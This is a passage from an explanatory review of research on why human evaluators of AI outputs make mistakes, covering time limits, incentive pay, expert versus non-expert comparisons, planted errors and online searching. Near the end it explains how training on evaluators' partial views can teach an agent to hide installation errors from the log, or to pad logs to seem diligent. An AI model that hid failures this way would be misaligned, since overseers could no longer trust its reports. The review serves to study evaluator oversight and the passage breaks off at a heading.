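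The experiment added very little time, so its gain of three percentage points is weak evidence that time matters little. In a pilot without a time limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds, and Sultan and colleagues left out the 2% of answers without a limit that took over a minute. Bago and colleagues had set their limit at the average time people needed to read a headline. Both experiments therefore show how accuracy changes only over the first few seconds. People with no limit still misjudged 27% of Sultan and colleagues' headlines, and nobody knows how many of those errors they would have corrected with five minutes to think or use a search engine.

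In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026), 110 people received three news items a day on their phones for two weeks. Each item was a new headline from a major outlet, a paraphrase by an early-2024 version of GPT-4, or a version into which GPT-4 had inserted misinformation. People were randomly given either seven seconds or unlimited time to read the item, and in both cases they could take as long as they wanted to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

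With unlimited reading time, people rated true items about 1.09 points higher than false ones. A seven-second limit reduced this gap by about a quarter, to about 0.82, almost entirely because people found the false items more believable. This is evidence that haste causes false approvals of AI-written text in everyday conditions. It is weaker evidence about how people review a model's long answers, where a few extra seconds would hardly matter but a few extra minutes might.

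### Assigned time and chosen time

Specialists also make effort-limited errors. *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), an interview with lead author Sokolovskaya, describes a pilot study of five hospital radiologists. Each radiologist reported on 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, which had been measured beforehand, and on 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60, and four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed. They evidently had the skill to avoid many of the mistakes they made when rushed. The sample is small, and Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals with a more typical mix of cases.

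By contrast, a comparison of reports by radiologists who set their own pace found no clear link between time and errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes the comparison, in which CT reports that contained discrepancies had taken 25.8 minutes on average and control reports 25.0, a difference well within chance. Someone who looked only at these records might conclude that time has no effect on accuracy.

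People spend longer on harder cases, which can hide the benefit of extra time. Suppose an evaluator spends two minutes on each easy output and gets 95% of them right, and spends ten minutes on each hard one and gets 70% right. If the evaluator had stopped after two minutes on the hard outputs, they would have got only 55% right. The extra eight minutes raised accuracy on hard outputs by 15 percentage points, but in the evaluator's records the long reviews are much less accurate than the short ones.

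Differences between people can create the opposite bias. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports Muroff and Berlin's observation that many slower radiologists attribute their pace to being more careful. If careful people are slow and also better at the job for other reasons, records will exaggerate how much the extra time helps them. Records of the hours peer reviewers spend on a paper can have both biases. When researchers assign time at random, it doesn't depend on the item's difficulty or the evaluator's temperament, so a difference in accuracy must come from the assignment.

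Experiments that assign evaluators a set amount of time also have weaknesses. Most shorten the time or remove a limit, and few require people to work longer than they would choose to. Evaluators can leave extra time unused, as they may have done in the 2022 experiment on machine-written summaries.

It is also risky to infer how much slowing down helps from how much speeding up hurts. In the earlier example, the evaluator who could find errors in 60 of 100 wrong outputs would catch 14 fewer if the review were cut from ten minutes to five, but only 7 more if it were extended to twenty. The radiologists who missed 10 more findings at double speed might have caught far fewer than 10 extra findings at half speed. Being forced to hurry may also disrupt a specialist's routine, which would make the harm from speeding up look even larger.

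### Paying for better work

Researchers can also give people a reason to try harder, instead of setting how much time they spend. In two early experiments on Amazon's crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people did more work when the pay was higher, but not better work. They attributed this to anchoring, in which workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, and so were no more motivated than the others. The form of payment mattered more than the amount, and paying for a quota of work produced better results at a lower cost than paying for each piece.

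*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) offers another explanation, that the early studies used fairly easy tasks. Later studies chose tasks on which people could do better by spending more time or effort, and higher pay did improve quality on those tasks.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, call such tasks "effort-responsive". They compared four tasks on Mechanical Turk, each paying a base of 50 cents, usually with a possible bonus of a dollar. The task most like checking an AI output was proofreading, in which workers looked for 20 planted spelling errors in an article of 500 to 700 words. Some workers could earn the bonus by finding 75% of the errors that others had found. They caught 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus. The bonus also helped when workers judged whether pairs of pictures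 were identical.

It made little or no difference on the other two tasks, probably for different reasons:

- **Transcribing handwriting.** Workers already got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, so there was little left to improve. On the harder of two samples, the bonus was associated with a rise from 92.3% to 93.5%, which could have been chance.
- **Transcribing speech in heavy accents.** Workers got only 75.4% of the words right, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Ho and colleagues tried three versions of the bonus, and none helped. Under one of them, workers did better than the unpaid-bonus group on 52 of the 97 words and worse on 44, much as chance would produce.

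The second result looks like an ability limit. Someone unfamiliar with an accent may not make out a word even on the tenth attempt, while someone who knows the accent might hear it at once. But workers might already have been trying their hardest without the bonus.

The proofreading experiments show why this is a serious possibility. Workers who had no bonus but knew that finding one error would guarantee their basic payment caught 1.5 fewer errors than workers without that guarantee. Apparently, people feared that a client would reject poor work, so they tried fairly hard even without a bonus. Paying workers an extra dollar unconditionally also led them to catch 1.3 more errors, perhaps because they had more to lose. This cost more per worker than the conditional bonus ($1.50 compared with about $0.97).

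Ho and colleagues also tested four levels of the proofreading bonus. Five cents had little or no effect, 50 cents had a clear effect, and a dollar added only a little more. The effect may have leveled off because workers had reached the limit of their skill, or because they didn't think the larger bonus was worth more effort.

Workers' beliefs about how many errors they needed to find also mattered. The article contained 20 errors, so a bonus for finding 25% of the errors that others found could never require more than 5. Yet workers with that target caught 1.9 more errors than workers with an explicit target of 5. Those with the percentage target didn't know how many errors the article contained and may have guessed that they needed more than 5. An evaluator who believes that a response probably has one mistake might similarly search less carefully after finding it.

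Ho and colleagues recommend that developers who want to know whether a bonus would help run a small pilot and plot each worker's time against the quality of their work. In their control groups, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more spelling errors found and 0.17 more picture pairs judged correctly. Time and quality were unrelated for both kinds of transcription. They acknowledge that these relationships aren't causal. Item difficulty is less of a problem than in the radiology records because everyone had similar material, but workers who take longer may still differ in care or skill.

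### When a flat response is informative

If better pay doesn't improve accuracy, it matters whether the pay changed effort. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that bonus size alone affected neither the quality of people's work nor their effort. Because larger bonuses didn't make workers try harder, the unchanged quality isn't evidence about their ability.

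As Ho and colleagues point out, even the smallest bonus in that study was four times the basic payment, so workers may already have been trying as hard as they could. The same study also found evidence against this, because effort and quality rose when the bonus increased from one task to the next and fell when it decreased. So at least some workers could have tried harder and were judging each bonus against the previous one.

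*Cognitive Biases*, by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, is a much stronger test because it used a very large bonus and recorded how long people took. In the experiment, 1,236 university students in Nairobi answered well-known reasoning problems. A right answer could earn either about $1.30 or about $130, chosen at random, and the larger amount was more than a typical participant's monthly income. The larger bonus increased the time spent by about 40%. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

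| Problem | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus | Largest gain consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 56 seconds | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Chance of disease after a positive test, in percentages | 142 seconds | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| The same kind of problem, in counts of people with a diagram | 191 seconds | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
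| Which cards to turn over to test a rule about numbers and colours | 52 seconds | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| The same logic, as a rule about the drinking age | 29 seconds | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

Only the gain on the trick questions was statistically significant. A fourth kind of problem, not shown in the table, measured how far an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. The large bonus had no detectable effect on this pull.

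One trick question says that a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and that the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10. Anyone who checks will see that the bat would then cost 110 and the pair 120, so the ball must cost 5. Extra effort helps here because the wrong answer is easy to expose. In another question, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman with a positive result then has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. But someone who doesn't know how to combine these numbers gets no signal that their answer is wrong, however often they reread the question.

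Enke and colleagues conclude that people often lack the right way of looking at a problem, and that trying harder doesn't easily give them one. How the card problem was presented mattered far more than how much people were paid. Across all levels of payment, 14% of answers were correct when the problem was about numbers and colours, compared with 57% when it was about who may drink beer. The two versions have identical logic, so people seem to have failed the abstract one mostly because they couldn't see what it required.

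This is the best evidence among these experiments that accuracy can stay flat while effort rises, but it covers only a few minutes of work. Time spent rose by an average of 72 seconds, and nobody used all of the session's 100 minutes. Some participants might have found the right method in an hour. Their confidence averaged 6.2 out of 7 on the trick questions and the card problems, and a large bonus gives people little reason to keep checking an answer they don't doubt. Participants were also solving problems themselves, while evaluators can sometimes recognise a good solution that they couldn't have produced.

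The study also illustrates why the time people choose to spend is a weak guide to the effect of effort. Among people offered the same bonus, each extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy across the problems. That average would hide the effect on the trick questions, where randomly assigning a larger bonus raised accuracy by ten points while adding less than a minute. The bonus may also have improved concentration, so the extra time may not account for the whole gain.

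People seem to overestimate how much incentives improve performance. Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to forecast the results. On average, the forecasters expected performance to be about a quarter better with the small bonus than with no bonus, and another quarter better with the large bonus than with the small one. A developer who relied on similar intuitions would probably spend too much on bonuses for difficult evaluation work.

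### Effort as labour, skill as capital

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) had already found a similar pattern across 74 papers. Payment most often left average performance unchanged, although it usually reduced the variation between people. It often improved performance on tasks where more effort leads to better results, such as recalling items or clerical work. But no replicated study had eliminated violations of rationality just by paying people more.

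They explain this by comparing thinking to production in economics. Effort is the labour, and knowledge and skill are the capital. The task determines how the two combine. Nearly every worker knows how to spell, so more effort in proofreading finds more errors. A crowdworker without medical training has almost none of the knowledge needed to judge whether two drugs interact, so more effort helps very little.

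The comparison also suggests that payment and time may help skilled evaluators more than unskilled ones, because specialists have more knowledge to apply in each extra minute. Thompson and Tangen's fingerprint experiment fits this idea, since qualified examiners gained more from extra viewing time than students did. But the pattern can't hold for every task, because a specialist may get everything right on an easy one in seconds, while a novice is still improving.

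In the economic comparison, there are three possible reasons why paying evaluators more might not improve their work: labour (effort) may already be at its maximum, capital (skill) may be missing, or the task may be so easy that neither helps. A flat response to payment doesn't identify which reason applies. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* describes a study in which payment affected moderately engaged workers but not very engaged or very disengaged ones. The average effect of payment could therefore be close to zero even if some workers were still making many effort-limited errors.

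### Paying annotators by hidden test questions

Performance pay requires a way to measure performance, which is difficult in RLHF because most comparisons have no reference label and two careful people may legitimately prefer different replies. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes hiding questions with clear answers among the ordinary ones. Annotators get a basic wage, plus a bonus if their answers to the hidden questions suggest they took enough care.

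Their mathematical analysis considers an annotator who knows about the scheme and dislikes effort. If the pass mark is fixed and there are many hidden questions, an annotator who scores well above the mark will almost certainly pass, so they can save effort by letting their score fall to just above it. The company has to adjust the pass mark and the bonus to prevent this, and some uncertainty about who will pass remains.

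As a result, extra test questions help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Let the shortfall be how much worse off the company is than if it could observe effort directly. With $n$ hidden questions and the best bonus of this kind, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Going from 25 hidden questions to 100 would reduce the shortfall by about 58%. If the annotator's effort didn't respond to the scheme, the risk of misjudging them would fall exponentially with the number of questions. In related work on annotators, Liu and colleagues show that a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality does better than a single pass mark. With $n$ hidden questions, the shortfall under this bonus shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so going from 25 to 100 would reduce it by 75%.

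The hidden questions have to look like ordinary ones, or annotators will be careful only when they spot a test. To find suitable questions, Liu and colleagues select the pairs where a reward model's prediction is most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the human choice in over 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions. Human experts can then filter the selection.

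The experiment involved 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific. It compared hidden questions with traditional attention checks, in which the question includes an instruction such as to select the first option. Annotators who got all the hidden questions right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who got any wrong. This gap was larger than with the attention checks, so the hidden questions were better at identifying good annotators. Because the experiment compared kinds of test question, it doesn't show how much a bonus would improve anyone's work.

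The method is limited in how well it can separate effort from ability, because questions chosen for their obvious answers test attention much better than expertise. A careful crowdworker could pass them all and still approve the false claim that clarithromycin and colchicine don't interact. The reward model also learns from human choices, so if most annotators share a misconception, it may be very certain of the wrong answer. A bonus based on that answer would penalise the few annotators who know better.

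A developer could mix hidden test questions into annotators' work, some easy and some that require specialist knowledge and that specialists have already answered. The developer could then offer a random half of the annotators a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus made annotators spend longer on both kinds of question but improved their answers only to the easy ones, their remaining errors on the specialist questions would probably be ability-limited.

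## Comparisons between experts and non-experts

An error that persists despite extra time and pay may still be obvious to a specialist. Researchers can test this by giving experts and non-experts the same task. The best-known comparison comes from GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of science questions that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023 to test AI models.

### Science questions and a search engine

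GPQA's main version has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*. Each question has four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time. According to a blog post by one of GPQA's creators, hosted by NYU, an expert wrote each question, another expert in the same field tried to answer it, and the writer could then revise it. A third expert and three non-experts also tried to answer each question.

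The non-experts were capable people with good reason to try hard. From the New World's *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark* describes them as PhD candidates in other fields. They could search the web freely and earn large bonuses for correct answers. They spent over 35 minutes per question on average, while the creator estimates that an expert's check takes roughly 15 minutes. Even so, the non-experts answered only 34% of questions correctly, compared with 65% for the experts.

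Correcting for lucky guesses makes the gap look wider. If people who didn't know an answer picked one of the four options at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

This is strong evidence of an expertise gap, because the non-experts had about twice as long and could look up whatever they thought relevant. It is weaker evidence that their accuracy had stopped rising, because they chose when to stop and nobody compared 35 minutes with 15 minutes or three hours.

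The size of the gap also reflects the choice of questions. GPQA was designed to contain questions that a search engine would not help non-experts answer, and it used non-experts' failures to check this. The result shows that such questions exist, but provides little evidence of how often an evaluator would meet one in ordinary work.

Answering a question also differs from judging a model's answer. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators guess whether an answer is right unless they know the answer themselves. The non-experts would then judge about 56% of answers correctly and the experts about 77%, compared with 50% from guessing alone. Real evaluators might do better because they can check the steps in the model's reasoning, or worse because the reasoning might persuade them that a wrong answer is right.

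### Experts' careless mistakes

The experts disagreed with the question's writer 35% of the time. GPQA's review of all the experts' responses found that, in a quarter of these disagreements, the expert acknowledged or described their own mistake. Adding these cases, about nine percentage points, to the original 65% gives the 74% that people often quote as expert accuracy.

The nine points are a rough measure of experts' effort-limited error, since an expert who recognizes a mistake on learning the answer presumably had the knowledge to avoid it. But this estimate relies on the pointing-out test, and some of these experts might not have found their mistake with another hour of work. Other experts may have made careless mistakes without saying so.

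Experts may also defer to the answer they are shown. The NYU post quotes an expert who admitted to a "careless mistake" on a physics question and said that elimination would have led to the right option. Another expert noticed that the question misapplied a term for quantum processes to a quantum state. The question also contained an incorrect formula. The first expert had accepted the blame without mentioning either problem.

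The other 26 points could come from flawed questions, gaps in the experts' knowledge, or mistakes that the experts never acknowledged. If all of these disagreements came from flawed questions, the nine points of recognised mistakes were the experts' only real errors. If none did, the recognised mistakes were about a quarter of their errors. The effort-limited share of expert error could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of it.

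GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, reduces the problem of flawed questions. It includes a question only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. LabIndex gives expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. If that figure covers the same experts' answers, the selection rule means that the other 19% were all clear mistakes. Experts may therefore make many avoidable errors even on sound questions in their own field.

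This matters more now that models outperform the experts. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed a top score of 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. If a model with this score and an expert who scored 81.3% made unrelated mistakes, the model would be right in about 83% of the cases where only one of them was, so an expert who rejected every answer that differed from their own would mostly reject correct ones.

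### Crowdworkers and professionals judging text

Earlier studies compared evaluators on text written by models that are now very dated. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowdworkers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The crowdworkers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, released in 2020.

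The crowdworkers often focused on the wrong features of the text. In a sample of their explanations, comments about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new groups. In the most effective, people judged three practice texts and then saw the right answers with explanations. The share of comments about content doubled, but accuracy rose only to 55%. Confidence rose more, with "definitely" answers increasing from about 50% to 65%.

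Three examples are very little training, so the result doesn't show that people can't learn the skill. The passages also ended soon after 100 words, and some may have contained nothing that would reveal their source to anyone. An expert group would have helped to show whether the evaluators lacked the skill to find evidence or had little evidence to find, but Clark and colleagues didn't include one.

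In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), crowdworkers and three experts, all English teachers, rated 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher they rated the human stories.

| Evaluators | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who saw one kind of story | 0.10 to 0.29 points | 0.02 to 0.27 points |
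| Crowdworkers who saw both kinds side by side | 0.44 points | 0.79 points |
| Teachers who saw one kind at a time | 0.65 points | 1.28 points |

Crowdworkers with no training in English teaching showed about two thirds of the teachers' gap between human and model stories when they saw a human story next to the model's. The other crowdworkers lacked a standard of comparison as well as expertise. The teachers had such a standard because they rated all the human stories a week before the model's. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale, whereas most crowdworkers rated only one or two.

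Some crowdworkers also hurried, and on average 42% of ratings came from people who typically took less than 40 seconds to read a story and rate it on four qualities. In one group that rated human stories, excluding them raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. This suggests that part of the gap between crowdworkers and teachers came from effort-limited errors, although people who rush may also differ in skill. The teachers spent longer on the model's stories (87 seconds on average) than on the human ones (70 seconds) because they tried to work out what the author had meant.

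Karpinska and colleagues also asked two of the teachers to rate 60 disputed stories again without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them disagreed with their own previous rating and attributed it to a lapse. These errors were effort-limited, or close to it, since the same person corrected them on a second look. Lack of world knowledge was another common reason for disagreement. After discussion, the teachers agreed on 80% of the stories and still disagreed on the rest because they differed in how strict they were.

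Professionals differ more sharply from crowdworkers in translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), both groups rated translated news on the same scale from 0 to 6. For English into German, the crowdworkers' average scores for ten sets of translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese into English, the crowdworkers ranked the two human translations second and seventh out of ten.

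Linguists had reworded one of the German translations as much as they could while keeping the meaning. The professionals still preferred it to all the machine translations, but the crowdworkers ranked two machine translations above it. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. An evaluator who judges a translation by how closely it follows the original wording could reject a good paraphrase however long they spent on it.

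Freitag and colleagues treat professional judgment as the standard, so any preference that translators share counts as correct. A separate group of professionals reached the same verdict on human translations by marking individual errors, which is harder to explain as a general preference. But neither the professionals nor the crowdworkers were given a fixed amount of time, so the crowdworkers may also have been less careful.

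Even professional translators can miss errors when they don't see enough of the text. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) treats the choice of raters and the context they see as separate factors. If a system translates a company's name differently in two neighbouring sentences, each sentence may look fine alone. A professional who sees only one of them can't detect the inconsistency, and neither could a better translator.

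### Expert and lay readers of newer models

The gap between experts and other readers also depends on what the model produces. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, and three AI models from 2024 imitate well-known authors. The writers and 131 lay readers then judged pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

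When the models were prompted with examples, the experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and the lay readers did in 44.0%. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained one of the models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs and the lay readers did in 68.9%. The gap between the groups shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the extra training removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to tell the excerpts apart. If so, the experts' advantage depended on faults that developers could remove. But the experts were giving preferences, with no reference label to check them against. They may have been right that the AI excerpts were better written, so the result doesn't show that they began making more errors.

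The experts agreed with each other much more than the lay readers did. They also wrote longer explanations (126 words against 79) and quoted the text more often. The difference in agreement probably reflects shared training, but the longer explanations could equally reflect greater effort.

However, experts don't always agree with each other. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI-written research plans about lung cancer. Their agreement score was negative, so two ratings of the same plan were no more alike than ratings of different plans. Possible reasons include a poor rating scale, too little rater training, and plans of very similar quality. Until researchers know which applies, an expert's score on such a task is a poor reference label for judging other raters.

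### Planted errors that experts missed

Planted errors give a clearer standard. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested 12 experts, all with a degree and teaching experience, on 12 teaching videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The experts scored each video on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and said how far they agreed. Dong and colleagues had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the originals on a five-point scale.

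The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. That is a $d'$ of about 1.1, well above chance but far from reliable. They caught 51% of scores that were too generous and 40% of scores that were too harsh. Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

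Many of the misses look effort-limited. Dong and colleagues excluded any planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so the evidence was in the video and subject knowledge should have mattered little. An expert who doubted a score could have rewatched the relevant part. Each expert also had 120 scores to check, which is a lot to do carefully.

But other explanations are possible. Judging whether a lesson's pace suits a particular pupil takes skill, and experts agreed only moderately in the scores they gave before seeing the AI's, so a planted error of two points may sometimes have been a defensible opinion. Experts also counted as catching an error only if they chose one of the two lowest levels of agreement, so someone who had doubts and chose the middle of the scale counted as missing it.

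An unplanned error in one biology video is a clearer example of an ability limit. The video placed DNA replication in prophase I, a stage of cell division, but replication happens before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they first scored the video, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge caught the mistake. The experts specialized in teaching, and most presumably knew less about cell biology. Rewatching the video would not have helped them, but consulting a textbook might have.

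Because Dong and colleagues screened out planted errors of this kind, the 44% figure is weak evidence of how often experts miss mistakes outside their own subject. The experiment also did not measure what share of the misses were effort-limited, because it did not vary how long the experts worked. A simple follow-up would be to give the same experts the items they missed, mixed with correct ones, and require them to rewatch the relevant passage. If they then caught more errors than a rise in false alarms could explain, the additional errors caught would have been effort-limited misses.

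### Crossing expertise with assigned time

Comparing experts with non-experts can't separate effort from ability if each group works at its own pace, and neither can varying the review time of people with the same expertise. To vary both expertise and time, researchers can give experts and non-experts the same outputs and randomly assign each person a review time. The invented figures below show how many of 100 planted errors each group might catch.

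| Evaluators | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30 | 44 | 45 |
| Experts | 50 | 72 | 80 |

The non-experts catch 15 more errors with an hour than with five minutes, so those errors were effort-limited for them. Almost all of that gain comes in the first 20 minutes. After an hour, the experts catch 35 more errors than the non-experts, which is the expertise gap at that time budget. Both groups miss another 20 errors. Giving some of the experts extra documents would show how many of these they missed because they lacked evidence.

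Simpler comparisons would give misleading answers. If researchers tested both groups for only five minutes, they would measure an expertise gap of 20 errors instead of 35. If they compared hurried non-experts with unhurried experts, they would measure a gap of 50. A study that lets crowdworkers and professionals choose their own pace could underestimate or overestimate the gap.

Experts and non-experts would need the same tools and pay, and the researchers would have to check that people used their allotted time. The material should include correct outputs, to measure false alarms. Researchers should also choose the errors before anyone tries to find them, because choosing errors that non-experts had missed would exaggerate the value of expertise.

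Testing whether experts gain more from extra time than non-experts do is difficult mainly because it requires a large sample. Researchers must compare two differences, which takes more data than measuring one. If catch rates were near 50%, they would need about 780 independent judgments in each of four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the groups' gains. At GPQA's pay rate of nearly $100 an hour, hour-long reviews in the experts' longer condition alone would cost about $78,000.

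In Thompson and Tangen's fingerprint experiment, which has this structure on a much smaller scale, examiners gained more from extra time than students did. But comparing prints is a visual skill, and a minute of viewing is too short to show what happens when someone without medical training spends an hour on a claim about drugs.

Among studies of AI-written text, the study by Karpinska and colleagues comes closest to separating effort-limited from ability-limited errors, because it includes crowdworkers and teachers, records their time, and has the teachers rate some stories again. But participants chose their own pace, and only the teachers rated stories twice. Assigning the crowdworkers a set time and having them rate stories again would have shown how many of their misjudgments came from rushing. GPQA would be even easier to adapt, since it already has questions, answers and an accuracy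 figure for unhurried non-experts. Researchers could give new non-experts 5, 35 or 120 minutes on the same questions and see whether accuracy stays near 34%.

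## Studies of claims evaluators cannot check and answers trained to win approval

Evidence gaps matter more when the evaluator's verdicts also train the model, because training then rewards whatever looks good from where the evaluator stands.

### Judging from an incomplete record

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, the evaluator compares two attempts at a task but sees only a record of each, such as a log file. The evaluator knows what they want and can judge any outcome they can see. They form a belief about what probably happened in each attempt and tend to prefer the one with the higher expected value.

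In the simplest example, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on Nvidia chips. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a setting that hides error messages. If the installation fails with error messages hidden, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had skipped it. The values below are invented for illustration.

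| Outcome | Value to the user | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 10 | A success message |
| CUDA skipped | 0 | Nothing |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | An error message |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. If half of all attempts succeed, installing normally is worth 3 on average and installing with errors hidden is worth 2, so the agent should install normally.

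But suppose that an evaluator who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a probability $p$ that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes it skipped the step. The silent log then looks worth $-6p$, and hiding errors looks worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-6p) = 5 - 3p$$

This is more than 3 whenever $p$ is below two thirds. An evaluator who puts $p$ at 20% would rate hiding errors at 4.4, and training on this evaluator's choices would teach the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, though the agent need not intend to deceive. When they trained an agent on choices from a simulated evaluator, it switched between hiding errors and installing normally exactly where their own version of this calculation predicted.

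Rereading the log wouldn't help, and even a better engineer couldn't use it to tell a hidden failure from a skipped step. More suspicion would remove the incentive to hide failures, but it can create another problem. In a second example, the normal log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. An evaluator who distrusts missing output then pushes the agent towards a long, detailed log that the user would rather not have. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

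They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best. Let $A$ be how good a model's outputs look on average, $V$ how good they are, $E^+$ the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate. Then

$$A - V = E^+ - E^-$$

The best-looking model has a higher $A$ and a lower $V$ than the best possible model, which makes the left side larger, so $E^+$ must be larger or $E^-$ smaller. When outputs are simply right or wrong, $E^+$ is the share of outputs that evaluators falsely approve and $E^-$ is the share they falsely reject. Training that raises approval without raising correctness must therefore make false approvals more common, false rejections rarer, or both.

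A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator saw and believed could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. The correction produced the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, the log of a successful installation was the same whether or not the agent had turned error messages off, so the evaluator's choices contained no information about how much they would mind the messages being off. With real people, the developer would also have to guess what each evaluator believed.

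### When searching for evidence backfires

An evaluator who lacks evidence can sometimes search for it. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether searching online helps people judge recent news articles. They used the most common verdict of six professional fact-checkers as the reference label. In the first experiment, they encouraged a random group of the 3,006 American participants to search online before judging each article. In the next three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. In the fifth, the researchers again compared two random groups and recorded the search results people saw.

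Searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles in all five experiments. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation of how accuracy would change if half the articles were false, counting any verdict other than "true" on a false article as correct.

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
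| 1. New articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1 point |
| 2. New articles, judged twice | +7.1 | +2.1 | −2 |
| 3. The same articles, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1 |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19, judged twice | +6.7 | +3.0 | −2 |
| 5. New articles, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 | +2 |

Searching mostly made people more willing to believe whatever they were reading. Overall accuracy barely changed even as false approvals rose, so looking at accuracy alone could suggest that searching had no effect. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to false.

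The recorded searches suggest a reason. People whose Google results included a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. People who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe them. Those who pasted in the article's headline or web address got at least one unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, while 63% of searches with both words returned unreliable sites. These comparisons aren't randomised, since people chose their own search terms.

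The fact-checkers could judge the same articles, so much of this looks like a gap in search expertise. That gap also limits how much search can help an evaluator of AI outputs. A crowdworker can probably find a standard drug warning, but if a model has repeated a rumour in its original wording, searching for that wording may lead back to the people spreading it.

Searching online doesn't always make misinformation more believable. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search, and the average score for content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic can't explain why this result differs from that of Aslett and colleagues, who also tested COVID-19 articles. The difference more likely comes from what people found when they searched.

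### Confident wording

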